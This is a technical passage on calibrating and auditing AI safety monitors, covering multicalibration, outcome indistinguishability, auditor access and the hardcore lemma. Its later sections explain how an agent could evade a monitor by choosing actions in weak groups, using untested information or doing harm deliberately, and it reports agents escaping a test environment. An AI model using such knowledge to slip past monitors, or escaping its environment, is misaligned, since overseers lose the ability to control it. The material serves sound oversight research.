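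On images and text, the 2017 algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, in one case from 7 points to 2. For a language model that detected toxic comments, it reduced the error from 6.0 points to 4.3, while isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2. The algorithms were sensitive to their settings and needed data held out from training. On a mortgage dataset, the best calibration required setting aside 40% of the training data and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

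Calibrating language models across groups also requires choosing the groups. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) formed them by clustering similar prompts and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Campos and colleagues grouped programs by complexity, length and programming language. Three models wrote 171,420 programs for three benchmarks, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests. Each program's initial score was the model's average confidence in the words and symbols it had produced.

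The table shows their results averaged over eight combinations of model and benchmark. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average success rate.

| Correction | Uses groups | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | −0.73 |
| Platt scaling (one curve fitted to all scores) | no | 0.15 |
| Linear regression with a term for each group | yes | 0.36 |
| 2017 algorithm | yes | −0.30 |
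| Revised algorithm with early stopping | yes | 0.35 |

Group information more than doubled the benefit, but the 2017 algorithm did worse than a constant score because it corrected combinations with too few cases and so fitted noise. Detommaso and colleagues' revised algorithm uses wider, overlapping score bands and stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer improves. Linear regression did about as well as the revised algorithm, although it targets only multiaccuracy.

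Platt scaling calibrated some groups very poorly. For one model's Rust programs, it left a mean squared calibration error of 0.25, or a typical gap of 50 percentage points. Both successful group methods reduced the typical gap to about 19 points. Campos and colleagues could label every program automatically by running its tests, but developers of safety monitors rarely have such a test for harm.

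*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that judge other models' answers. The judge compares two answers, and its score is its confidence that the first is better. The paper treats each known bias of such judges as a violation of multicalibration over a collection of groups. Correcting these violations reduced the biases and made the judges more accurate on five benchmarks.

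The largest deployment is at Meta, where engineers often could not say which groups mattered. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that finds them. The method trains decision trees on each case's features and current score. Each tree sorts cases into small sets, which can be defined by several features and a range of scores, so the trees serve as the weak learner. The method then corrects the scores and repeats the process until the error on separate data stops falling.

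On 11 public datasets, across a large, automatically generated collection of groups, MCGrad reduced the statistical evidence of miscalibration in the worst group by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the 2017 algorithm. On the hand-picked groups from Hansen and colleagues, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the 2017 algorithm, even though MCGrad was not given the groups. Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The choice of groups probably explains part of the disagreement, since a method that ignores groups is more likely to leave one badly miscalibrated when there are many.

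In live tests on 27 models at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. On another platform, it lowered the expected calibration error of 86% of 120 models, but the error rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues traced most of the failures they examined to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved that the error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Their experiments confirmed that the method must stop early to work on new data.

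When harm is rare, a sample may contain no harmful cases among the lowest scores, and a tree could then push those scores to zero although some risk remains. To prevent this, MCGrad requires the sum of S(1 − S) over each set of cases to reach 20. This takes about 20,000 cases at a score of 0.1%, and about 200,000 at 0.01%. A weak group smaller than that is protected from a correction based on too few cases, but it also gets no correction of its own. Early stopping does not protect the scores if the cases change after training, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad may then make the scores worse.

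## Outcome indistinguishability and the auditor's access

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) replaces multicalibration's list of groups with a list of tests. Each test receives a case and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or one simulated by a weighted coin toss, with the monitor's score as the probability of harm. The monitor passes if no test on the list can tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

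### The definition

A monitor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test A in a stated class,

|P(A(x, Y) = 1) − P(A(x, Ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε

- x is a case drawn at random from those the monitor meets in use.
- Y is the real outcome of x, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.
- Ỹ is a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability S(x), the monitor's score for x.
- A is a distinguisher, a program or person that returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no).
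- The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage, and ε is the largest advantage allowed.

The monitor fails if a distinguisher answers "yes" noticeably more or less often on simulated outcomes than on real ones. A "yes" therefore doesn't mean the monitor has passed. For example, a distinguisher might answer "yes" to every harmful action that uses the network.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the idea with outcomes that are fixed in advance but look random. Suppose that half of all actions are certain to cause harm and the rest are certain not to, but no efficient observer can guess which are which. For example, each action might run an encrypted program whose harmfulness depends on something only the key would reveal. The best feasible score is then 50% for every action. The simulated outcome is a fair coin toss, and no one can distinguish it from the real outcome without the key or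 an enormous amount of computing time.

Yet 50% is the wrong probability for each of these actions, since the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues note that scores can pass every efficient test without being close to the true probabilities, so a developer can end up with an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose.

Dwork and colleagues show that a stricter definition, requiring that nobody can tell the scores from the true probabilities, would demand too much. One test receives a case, its real outcome, and either the score or the true probability. It returns "no" with a chance equal to the gap between that number and the outcome. When the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, scores can pass this test only if they are also close to the true probabilities. No efficient monitor could pass it in the encrypted example.

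### Four levels of access

A distinguisher may also learn something about the monitor itself. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with real or simulated outcomes, and the audit becomes more demanding as the board's access grows:

- With no access, the board sees only the files and outcomes.
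- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample.
- With oracle access, it can query the program about any other patient, real or invented.
- With code access, it can read the program.

The second example in the previous section shows why it matters whether a distinguisher can see the scores. The monitor scored 10,000 actions at 1% and 2,000 at 20%, and its average score for network actions was correct. A distinguisher that returns yes to harmful network actions does so for 210 of the 12,000 real outcomes and an average of 210 of the simulated ones, so it has no advantage. If it can see the scores, it can return yes only to harmful network actions that scored 1%. There are 91 of these among the real outcomes and an average of 10 among the simulated ones, which gives an advantage of about 0.7 percentage points.

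An auditor who can query the monitor could also split a long shell command into parts and ask for a score for each. If one part scores 90% and the whole command scores 1%, the auditor has reason to expect more harm than the monitor predicts.

Queries add power only if the auditor chooses them after seeing the case. Suppose the auditor queries the monitor without limit beforehand, summarises what they learned in a note of t bits, and then loses access. Dwork and colleagues prove that a sample-access guarantee can cover this auditor. The developer adds 2^t copies of the auditor's test to the class of tests, each with a different possible note built in. One copy contains the note the auditor actually wrote, so if no copy has an advantage above ε, the auditor doesn't either.

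A fact such as "the monitor ignores everything after the first 10,000 characters" fits in a short note, even if the auditor found it by reading the code. The questions about the parts of a shell command don't fit in a short note because they depend on the command.

### Why tests and groups are interchangeable

With no access, outcome indistinguishability amounts to multiaccuracy. For any group g, take the distinguisher that returns yes when the action is in g and the outcome is harm. Its rate of yes answers is P(g) × P(Y = 1 | g) on real outcomes and P(g) × E[S | g] on simulated ones, so

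advantage = P(g) × |P(Y = 1 | g) − E[S | g]|

The last factor is the multiaccuracy error for g. If every distinguisher of this kind has a small enough advantage, the monitor is multiaccurate.

Conversely, any deterministic distinguisher defines two groups of actions, which may overlap. The first contains the actions to which it answers yes if harm occurs, and the second contains those to which it answers yes if no harm occurs. Its rate of yes answers depends only on how often harm occurs in the first group and how often it doesn't in the second. If the average score is within ε/2 of the harm rate in both groups, the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε.

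For sample access, the same argument works with groups divided by score, such as "network actions that scored 1%", and gives multicalibration. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the distinguisher sees the score and the outcome but not the action. Gopalan and Hu prove a formula that implies the expected calibration error is the largest advantage any such distinguisher can have.

The two guarantees are equivalent only if the tolerances are adjusted, because a group's error counts towards the advantage in proportion to the group's size. An error of one percentage point in a group with 1% of all actions gives an advantage of only 0.01 percentage points. Guaranteeing multicalibration requires an even smaller advantage. If the permitted error is α, the smallest group contains a share γ of actions and scores are rounded to m values, Dwork and colleagues require an advantage of at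 most α²γ/m, which is one in a hundred million when α and γ are both 1% and m is 100. The reverse requires only a small adjustment, since multicalibration to within ε/4 guarantees an advantage of at most ε.

### What each level costs

Dwork and colleagues construct a suitable monitor by repeated correction, as in the multicalibration algorithm, except that each correction uses the answers of a distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε. The monitor starts by giving every action a score of 50%. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least 3ε²/4, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or about 3,300 when ε is 1%. This limit does not depend on how complicated the causes of harm are.

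The size of the finished monitor depends heavily on the auditor's access. In the table, size is the number of elementary logic gates in a circuit, s is the size of the largest distinguisher, q is the number of queries it makes about each case, and d is the number of bits that describe a case.

| Auditor's access | Monitor size that is always enough |
|---|---|
| None, or scores for the sample | of order s/ε² |
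| Queries | s × q^k, with k of order 1/ε² |
| Code | d^(2^k), with k of order 1/ε² |

The figure for code access applies to distinguishers whose size may grow as a fixed power of the length of the monitor's code. For sample access, *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends the result to outcomes with L possible values, such as different kinds of harm. The monitor then needs to call distinguishers only on the order of (log L)/ε² times.

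Queries make the monitor grow much faster because each corrected monitor has to contain the distinguisher that exposed the previous one. Each adjustment adds two copies of a distinguisher, so without queries the monitor grows steadily. If the distinguisher makes q queries per case, each copy must also contain q copies of the old monitor to answer them, and each adjustment multiplies the monitor's size by about 2q + 1. At ten queries per case, ten adjustments could make the monitor about 17 trillion times as large.

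Dwork and colleagues give evidence that no construction can avoid all of this growth, though a cleverer one might avoid some. Their argument uses k-cliques, which in a social network are sets of k people who all know one another. Researchers believe that counting the k-cliques among n people takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to k. The task is much easier with help from someone who can count (k − 1)-cliques. The helper counts the (k − 1)-cliques among each person's acquaintances, and the sum of the n answers divided by k is the number of k-cliques. For example, in a group of four people who all know each other, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs. The total is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the correct number of triangles (3-cliques), 4.

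Dwork and colleagues imagine a world in which each case describes a network and the outcome depends on the number of cliques of a certain size in it. Each clique size has its own type of case and its own distinguisher. The distinguisher for the smallest size can check outcomes by itself, so a predictor that passes must be right about nearly all of these cases. The next distinguisher can then use the predictor's answers about small cliques to check outcomes that depend on larger ones, and so on up to the largest size. The predictor may still be wrong about a few networks, so the distinguishers replace each question with several randomised ones and combine the answers. Each distinguisher takes only about n³ steps, but the predictor has to do the full count for the largest cliques, which could take vastly longer.

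The result holds even when the permitted advantage is as large as 1/(100k), where k is the number of types. It implies that the effort required under query access can grow exponentially in 1/ε. The construction requires effort that grows exponentially in 1/ε², so a better method could still narrow the gap.

Dwork and colleagues see this as a scientific argument for giving auditors at least query access to risk-scoring algorithms, such as those courts use, rather than only a record of past predictions. An auditor who can query the algorithm may be able to run much stronger tests with the same computing power. The theorem concerns a case constructed to make queries valuable, so it doesn't establish that queries would expose more faults in any particular monitor. But an auditor can use the same technique on a monitor by splitting up a shell command and checking the monitor's output for the whole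 command against its outputs for the parts.

### What access auditors have in 2026

Outside evaluators of AI companies usually have some query access to the AI model, but not to its monitor. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), they can often prompt the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, but they cannot examine its internals and have only days to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access is at the developer's discretion. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to provide "appropriate" access, which is a vague requirement.

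An evaluator whose prompt is refused may learn that some safeguard flagged it, but not what score the monitor gave. An audit for outcome indistinguishability requires the scores as well as real cases with known outcomes, which an evaluator cannot get by sending prompts.

Auditors sometimes have less than query access, even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

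Some evaluators now have much more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to get similar access and would publish its risk assessments. Such access could include a monitor's code. But Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

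How much an auditor gains from deeper access depends on what the auditor is trying to measure. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was large enough, while more access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Multiaccuracy also compares averages, so an auditor checking it probably needs labelled cases more than access to the monitor's internals.

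Another task was to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. They did better when they could see the model's raw score, and better still when they could see its internal layers. In any audit where the developer supplies the monitor's scores, the auditor may therefore be unable to tell whether they are genuine.

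Access to internals helped most in detecting lies by language models, but the benefit was fragile. Goyal and colleagues measured how often an auditor ranked a lie above an honest reply, where 50% is chance. Auditors reached 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, and 92% with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With full access and all the data, they reached 99%, but they averaged 67% on kinds of lie they had not trained on.

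### A real-or-simulated audit

The definition of outcome indistinguishability translates directly into an experiment that a developer could run on a monitor:

1. Draw 2,000 transcripts at random from real use and split them at random into two arms of 1,000.
2. In the real arm, have people label each transcript as harmful or harmless without seeing its score.
3. In the simulated arm, draw each label from the monitor's score, so that a transcript scored 30% has a 30% chance of the label "harmful".
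4. Shuffle the transcripts and give them to the auditors with their labels and scores and, if the audit allows queries, a connection to the monitor.
5. Ask the auditors which labels are real. Their advantage is the share of yes answers in the real arm minus the share in the simulated arm.

If the auditors answer yes about half the time, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

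and the 95% error bar is about ±4.4 points. A measured advantage of 3 points could therefore be due to chance, and a measured advantage of zero doesn't rule out a true one of 4 points. Reducing the error bar to one point takes about 19,200 transcripts in each arm.

If the auditor is a program, the developer can get more from each label by running the program twice on every real transcript, once with each possible label. The advantage is then the average of

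(Y − S) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))

which needs no simulated arm. The second factor is never outside the range from −1 to 1, so the estimate has little noise when most scores are close to the outcomes. If 10% of actions are harmful and all of them score 10%, the error bar for 1,000 transcripts is at most about ±1.9 points.

Labelling mistakes can make a good monitor seem to have failed. For example, if the labellers mark some obviously harmless transcripts as harmful, auditors may recognise the real arm by those errors.

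Auditors can tell real outcomes from simulated ones much better when they see many transcripts together than when they judge them one at a time. Suppose a monitor scores every action at 1% when 2% are harmful. For a single transcript, the best possible advantage is one percentage point. With a batch of 1,000, an auditor can count the harmful labels and return yes if there are at least 15. Real outcomes produce 20 on average and simulated ones 10, so the advantage is about 80 percentage points.

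Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on this gain for auditors with query access. If no distinguisher of a given size has an advantage above ε/m on one case, none of that size has an advantage above ε on a batch of m. Their proof turns a real batch into a simulated one by replacing one outcome at a time. If the m replacements together change the rate of yes answers by more than ε, then each changes it by more than ε/m on average, and a distinguisher for single cases could use that difference to exceed the ε/m limit. A developer who wants to pass audits of 1,000 transcripts at a time may therefore need a tolerance a thousand times as strict as for audits of single transcripts.

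### When harm is rare

The allowed advantage ε is a share of all cases, so when harm is rare, even a small ε can include all the harmful cases. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that the largest advantage any test can have equals the average gap between the score and the true probability of harm. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and the average score is also 0.1%, this gap is at most the sum of the two, so no test can have an advantage above 0.2%, whatever its computing power or access to the monitor.

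A monitor could reach this limit by being as wrong as possible. Suppose it scores one harmless action in every thousand at 100% and every other action at 0%. It misses every harmful action and raises only false alarms, yet it satisfies outcome indistinguishability against every possible distinguisher with ε = 0.2%. A monitor that scores every action at 0% satisfies it with ε = 0.1%.

The experiment with 1,000 transcripts per arm could not expose either monitor, because its error bar of 4.4 points is more than twenty times the largest possible advantage. A test that returns yes only for harmful transcripts has a narrower error bar, but at these rates it is nearly 0.3 points, which is still larger than that advantage.

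Monitor A, which misses 5 harmful actions in a weak group of 50, would also pass. Even a distinguisher that is given the weak group's definition can have an advantage of only about 0.01 points, because the group makes up one action in 2,000.

Hu and colleagues discuss a similar problem for self-driving cars. A system that misjudges obstructions on the road 1% of the time could make all its mistakes on the important ones, such as parked vehicles, and none on fallen leaves. They recommend choosing distinguishers that concentrate on serious errors. This helps the developer decide where to look, but a rare error still gives a distinguisher only a small advantage, so the tolerance must be small compared with the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1% and the tolerance is a tenth of that, or 0.01%, the method of Dwork and colleagues would need on the order of 100 million labelled cases for each round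 of correction.

An auditor can avoid the problem of scale by comparing only harmful cases. The real arm then contains transcripts that led to harm, and the simulated arm contains transcripts drawn with probability proportional to their scores, to represent those that would have led to harm if the scores were correct. The advantage is a share of harmful cases, so it can reach 100%. The auditor must also compare the sum of the scores with the number of harmful transcripts, because drawing in proportion to the scores hides any error that multiplies every score by the same factor.

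To study misses, the auditor uses only transcripts that the monitor passed. For monitor A, all 5 cases in the real arm come from the weak group. In the simulated arm, only 50 in 99,905 do, or 0.05%, because all passed actions have the same score. A distinguisher that returns yes for the weak group therefore has an advantage of almost 100 percentage points. Five cases are enough to rule out chance, provided the auditor chose the group before seeing them. But finding those five requires labelling all 99,905 passed actions, and at the same rate, filling a real arm with 1,000 misses would take about 20 million labels.

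## The hardcore lemma

A low miss rate and unpredictable misses can each occur without the other, as monitors A and B show. The hardcore lemma, a theorem about how hard functions are to compute, connects the two properties when no monitor of limited size can achieve a lower failure rate. The unavoidable errors can then be traced to a set of cases in which such monitors can hardly predict harm better than by guessing at random.

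The lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, is that if every program of a certain size is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, then one fixed set of inputs is extremely hard for all programs of a smaller size. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) explains that this is surprising because different programs may be wrong on different inputs.

### The statement

Let C be a collection of simple programs, each of which labels actions harmful or harmless. Choose an error rate δ and a small margin ε. According to the version in Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, at least one of these is then true:

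- **Easy case:** a vote among on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² programs from C is right about at least a share 1 − δ of all actions.
- **Hard case:** there is a set containing at least a share 2δ of all actions on which every program in C is right at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of the time.

Strictly, the hard case gives each action a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at least 2δ times the number of actions.

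Impagliazzo's proof gave a set containing a share δ of all actions, and Thomas Holenstein raised this to 2δ in 2005. No proof can guarantee a larger share, because a program that is perfect outside the set and guesses inside it is wrong on half of the set, or a share δ of all actions. Conversely, by the same calculation, if such a set exists, every program in C must be wrong on roughly a share δ of all actions.

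The vote in the easy case is a much larger program than those in C. If δ is 0.1% and ε is one percentage point, the vote needs roughly 70,000 programs from C. So to conclude that a hard set exists for programs of one size, a developer must assume that programs tens of thousands of times larger also make errors at rate δ. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, proves that a size gap of this kind is unavoidable in almost all settings of interest.

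### The idea of the proof

One proof, which Impagliazzo credited to Noam Nisan, uses a game between an adversary, who picks a set containing a share δ of all actions, and a learner, who picks a program from C. The learner's payoff is the fraction of the set that the program labels correctly. Both players may choose at random. By the minimax theorem, the game has a value, an average payoff that the learner can guarantee and that the adversary can keep the learner from exceeding.

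If the value is at most 1/2 + ε, the adversary can pick sets at random in a way that keeps every program's expected payoff at or below 1/2 + ε. Weighting each action by how often the adversary includes it gives the hard set.

If the value is higher, the learner has a random mix of programs that does better than 1/2 + ε on every set of share δ. The mix can do no better than 1/2 + ε only on actions that make up less than a share δ, since otherwise the adversary could pick those actions. On all other actions, more than half of the mix is right, so a majority vote among enough programs drawn from it is almost always right, which gives the easy case.

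The argument yields a set of share δ. Gopalan and colleagues trace the missing factor of two to hinge loss, a training loss that penalises low-confidence predictions as well as wrong ones. The largest share a hard set can have equals the lowest hinge loss of any weighted sum of the programs, apart from a small penalty for large weights. With suitable rounding, that loss is at least twice the error rate.

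### When harm is rare

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful and that no simple monitor makes fewer errors than one that labels every action safe. That monitor makes 100 errors, so δ is 0.1% and the hard set makes up 0.2% of the actions, or about 200.

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* gives a formula for such a set, using calibrated scores that also satisfy a weighted form of multiaccuracy. At any score v below 50%, each harmful action gets a weight of 1 and each harmless action gets a weight of v/(1 − v). If every action scores 0.1%, each harmless action has a weight of 1/999, so the 99,900 harmless actions have a total weight of 100. The 100 harmful actions also have a total weight of 100, so they make up half of the weight in the set.

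One can turn the weights into a set by including every harmful action and picking each harmless one with probability 1/999. The set then contains 100 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, and no simple program can tell them apart much better than by guessing.

The 200 actions represent a share of a much larger population. If there were only 200 actions, a program that guesses would have about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 right, so a collection of a thousand programs would probably include a few that did so by luck. Versions of the lemma that guarantee a set instead of weights therefore limit the number of programs in the collection.

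### Can an observer recognise the hard set?

The lemma does not rule out an observer who can recognise the 200 actions and would therefore know that each has a 50% chance of being harmful, 500 times the base rate.

Suppose the 200 actions are all of one visible kind, such as edits to scheduled jobs, and no simple program can tell which half is harmful. A monitor that flags every action of this kind catches all 100 harmful ones but raises 100 false alarms, so it makes as many errors as the monitor that calls everything safe. The assumption that no simple monitor makes fewer errors still holds, and these 200 actions are the hard set.

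| | Harm scattered | Harm in one visible kind |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| Errors if the monitor calls everything safe | 100 | 100 |
| Hard set | 100 harmful actions and about 100 random harmless ones | the 200 actions of that kind |
| Harm rate if an agent picks the riskiest kind it can recognise | 0.1% | 50% |

Most developers would gladly accept 100 false alarms to stop 100 harmful actions. But in the lemma, a miss and a false alarm each count as one error, so a monitor that does this scores the same as one that always answers "safe". Showing that no simple monitor beats "always safe" therefore doesn't show that the misses are unpredictable.

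Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) give a similar counterexample in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*. One visible bit of the input determines whether the probability of a "yes" is 75% or 100%. The best guess is "yes" either way, so the bit does not reduce the number of errors, but anyone who sees it can estimate the probability of a "yes" more accurately.

### A hard set in every piece

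Casacuberta and colleagues use multicalibration to prove a stronger lemma that separates the two situations in the table. The lemma divides all actions into on the order of 1/ε pieces, each corresponding to a group of actions that share a score. A program of moderate size can compute which piece an action belongs to. For each piece, let b be the smaller of its shares of harmful and harmless actions. Every piece that is not too small contains a hard set that makes up a share 2b of the piece's actions.

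This version holds whether or not harm is hard to predict. If it is easy to predict, nearly every piece is almost entirely harmful or almost entirely harmless, so b is close to zero and the hard sets are tiny. In the example with one visible kind, those 200 actions can form their own piece, with b equal to 50%, and the whole piece is hard. If harm is scattered, all 100,000 actions can form a single piece with b equal to 0.1%.

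Within a piece, no program in the collection can distinguish the harmful actions from the harmless ones. The harmless members of the hard set can be a random sample of the piece's harmless actions, so the programs cannot distinguish them from the rest either. An observer limited to those programs therefore cannot recognise the hard set within its piece. An observer who could would have information about harm beyond the score, so the scores would not be multicalibrated against that observer.

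When harm is rare, this protection requires a very small tolerance ε. In a piece where a share v of actions is harmful, a program may output yes on harmful and harmless actions at rates that differ by up to ε/(v(1 − v)). If v is 0.1%, a tolerance of 0.1% allows any difference. Limiting the difference to one percentage point requires a tolerance of about 0.001%.

The original lemma follows from the stronger one. A program can find which piece an action belongs to and guess the more common outcome there, so its error rate is the average of b over all actions. If every program of that size is wrong on at least a share δ of actions, this average is at least δ, and the hard sets together make up at least a share 2δ of all actions.

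Combining the hard sets can concentrate the result on too few actions. Suppose two pieces each contain 50,000 actions, one with 10 harmful actions and the other with 90. Their hard sets contain 20 and 180 actions, respectively. Casacuberta and colleagues proposed choosing a piece with probability proportional to its size and then drawing from its hard set. The pieces are the same size, so half of the draws would come from the 20 actions in the smaller hard set, making the result as concentrated as a set of 40. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* identifies this gap and repairs it by combining the weights directly, which keeps all 200 actions.

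That paper also compares how many simple programs each method needs. Building one overall hard set from multicalibration can take on the order of 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) of them. Ordinary calibration and the weighted form of multiaccuracy together give a set of the same size with on the order of 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 10%, that is ten thousand programs instead of a billion billion. But the second method does not guarantee a hard set inside every piece, so a developer who wants unpredictable misses at each score still needs multicalibration.

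### Hardness and pseudoentropy

Entropy measures how random an outcome is, and pseudoentropy measures how random it looks to observers with limited computing power. For the encrypted programs in the previous section, the entropy is zero and the pseudoentropy is one bit.

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* describes how this relates to prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, the following two conditions are equivalent, apart from negligible errors:

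- No efficient program predicts the outcome correctly more than a share 1 − δ of the time.
- Efficient programs cannot distinguish the real outcomes from simulated ones that nobody, even with unlimited computing power, could predict more than a share 1 − δ of the time.

This equivalence is another form of the hardcore lemma with the best density, 2δ. Given a hard set, one can produce the simulated outcomes by keeping the real outcome of every action outside the set and tossing a coin for every action inside it. Any predictor then gets half the coin tosses wrong, which is a fraction δ of all actions.

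The paper also gives a short proof. It takes scores that satisfy outcome indistinguishability against tests that see the scores, and simulates outcomes from them. One test checks whether the outcome is the one that the score makes more probable. Real and simulated outcomes must pass this test about equally often. An efficient program can guess the more probable outcome, so this guess is right at most a share 1 − δ of the time for real outcomes, and therefore at most about that often for simulated ones. No other way of guessing can do better on the simulated outcomes, because the scores are their true probabilities.

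Shannon entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits used earlier for conditional mutual information, can distinguish the two situations in the table, although error rates cannot. If harm is scattered, every action looks like a 0.1% risk, with an apparent entropy of 0.0114 bits. If harm is confined to one visible kind of action, the 200 actions of that kind look like fair coin tosses, at one bit each, and the rest look certain to be safe, so the average is only 0.002 bits. These are also the lowest average log losses that a simple monitor can achieve in the two situations. A developer who compares monitors by log loss could therefore discover the visible kind, which can't be found from error rates.

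The 2025 paper proves that a single predictor can come close to the highest apparent randomness for many measures at once, including Shannon entropy and the measure based on the best guess. Multiaccuracy and a limited form of calibration are enough for this. For common measures, they also avoid the exponential growth in the predictor's size that full multicalibration can require when there are many possible outcomes.

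Gopalan and colleagues reverse the construction by keeping the real outcomes inside the hard set and replacing those outside it with coin tosses. The simple programs then cannot distinguish the resulting outcomes from coin tosses. The more outcomes that must be replaced, the easier the original outcomes were to predict. In the example with 100 harmful actions, coin tosses must replace the outcomes of about 99,800 actions, because "always safe" is such a good guess.

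### One monitor, and stronger observers

The lemma concerns the lowest error rate that any program of a certain size can achieve. A developer who tests a monitor and finds that it misjudges 0.1% of actions has not shown that every other program of that size does at least as badly. If the monitor overlooks an obvious warning sign, some of its misses are predictable and need not belong to any hard set. Failed attempts to build a better monitor are evidence, but not proof, that the remaining errors are unavoidable.

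The lemma also does not give the developer a list of the hard actions. The formula for the weights uses the real outcomes, so a developer can calculate the weights only for actions whose outcomes are already known.

The hard set looks random only to programs in the chosen collection. A larger program might label every action in it correctly. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem can't be avoided in general, because no small predictor can fool all larger distinguishers of polynomial size. If the monitored system can run computations outside the collection, it may be able to identify the 100 harmful actions exactly, even though no simple monitor can tell them apart from the harmless half of the hard set.

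## When the monitored system chooses its own actions

A monitor's scores describe a population of actions, but an AI agent takes only the actions it chooses. The main reason to want a guarantee of unpredictable misses is that the agent then gains no advantage over the monitor by choosing its actions. This argument fails if the agent uses information the auditors never tested or does harm deliberately.

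### The selection argument

The argument has two premises:

1. The system chooses its actions using some information, W.
2. Among actions with the same score, W does not help predict harm, and the scores are calibrated.

It follows that the harm rate among the chosen actions equals their average score. To prove this, let D = 1 when the system takes an action that is open to it:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1) = E[ P(Y = 1 | S, W) | D = 1 ]

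= E[ S | D = 1 ]

The first line averages the probability of harm over the chosen actions. It holds because S and W together determine which actions the system chooses. The second line replaces that probability with the score, by premise 2.

The developer can therefore predict the harm by adding up the scores of the chosen actions, regardless of why the agent chose them. The agent can raise its harm rate only by choosing actions with higher scores, and the developer can see those scores. A low miss rate doesn't provide this assurance, because an agent can keep to a group of actions that the monitor judges poorly, such as monitor A's weak group.

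The proof would still work if the system knew things that predict harm, as long as its choices did not depend on them.

Real scores meet the guarantee only approximately, and selection magnifies the remaining error. The chosen actions are a group like any other, so if no distinguisher has an advantage above ε, their harm rate differs from their average score by at most ε/P(D = 1), where P(D = 1) is the fraction of available actions that the system chooses. If the system chooses one in 1,000 and ε is 0.01%, the harm rate could exceed the average score by 10 percentage points. Selection weakens a bound on the rate of passed harm in the same way, so the uninformative-miss guarantee protects better than such a bound only if its tolerance is much smaller than that rate.

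### Where the premises fail

Auditors can test only the information they have. Suppose they find that, among deletions the monitor scored at 0.1%, neither the type of file nor the time of day predicts harm. But a coding agent may have read, an hour earlier, which folders hold the only copy of a client's records. If this affects which folders it deletes, far more than 0.1% of its deletions with that score can cause harm. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend harm, since training could have made it favour those folders for an unrelated reason, such as their size.

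The proof also assumes that the system only selects among risks and does not alter them. Suppose making a temporary copy of a customer database scores 0.1% because the audited agents nearly always deleted the copy afterwards. If an agent stops deleting its copies, the same action will often cause leaks but still score 0.1%. Tests of earlier copies could not have revealed this. A developer can have the monitor score whole tasks instead of single actions, so that the score includes the later steps, but it may then arrive after the leak.

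An audit can remain valid after further training. If the new version only changes how often it takes the kinds of action that the auditors tested, the change is just another selection and the proof still applies. But the audit provides no evidence about kinds of action that the old version never took, or about information that only the new version can use.

### Deliberate harm

A system that does harm deliberately knows which of its actions are harmful, so the monitor's misses are never unpredictable to it. Suppose a monitor gives each of 10,000 actions a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and 10 of them are harmful, all deliberately. An outsider would also put the chance at 0.1% for each action, but the system knows which 10 are harmful.

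As with any observer who already knows the outcomes, only a perfect monitor can give the guarantee against such a system.

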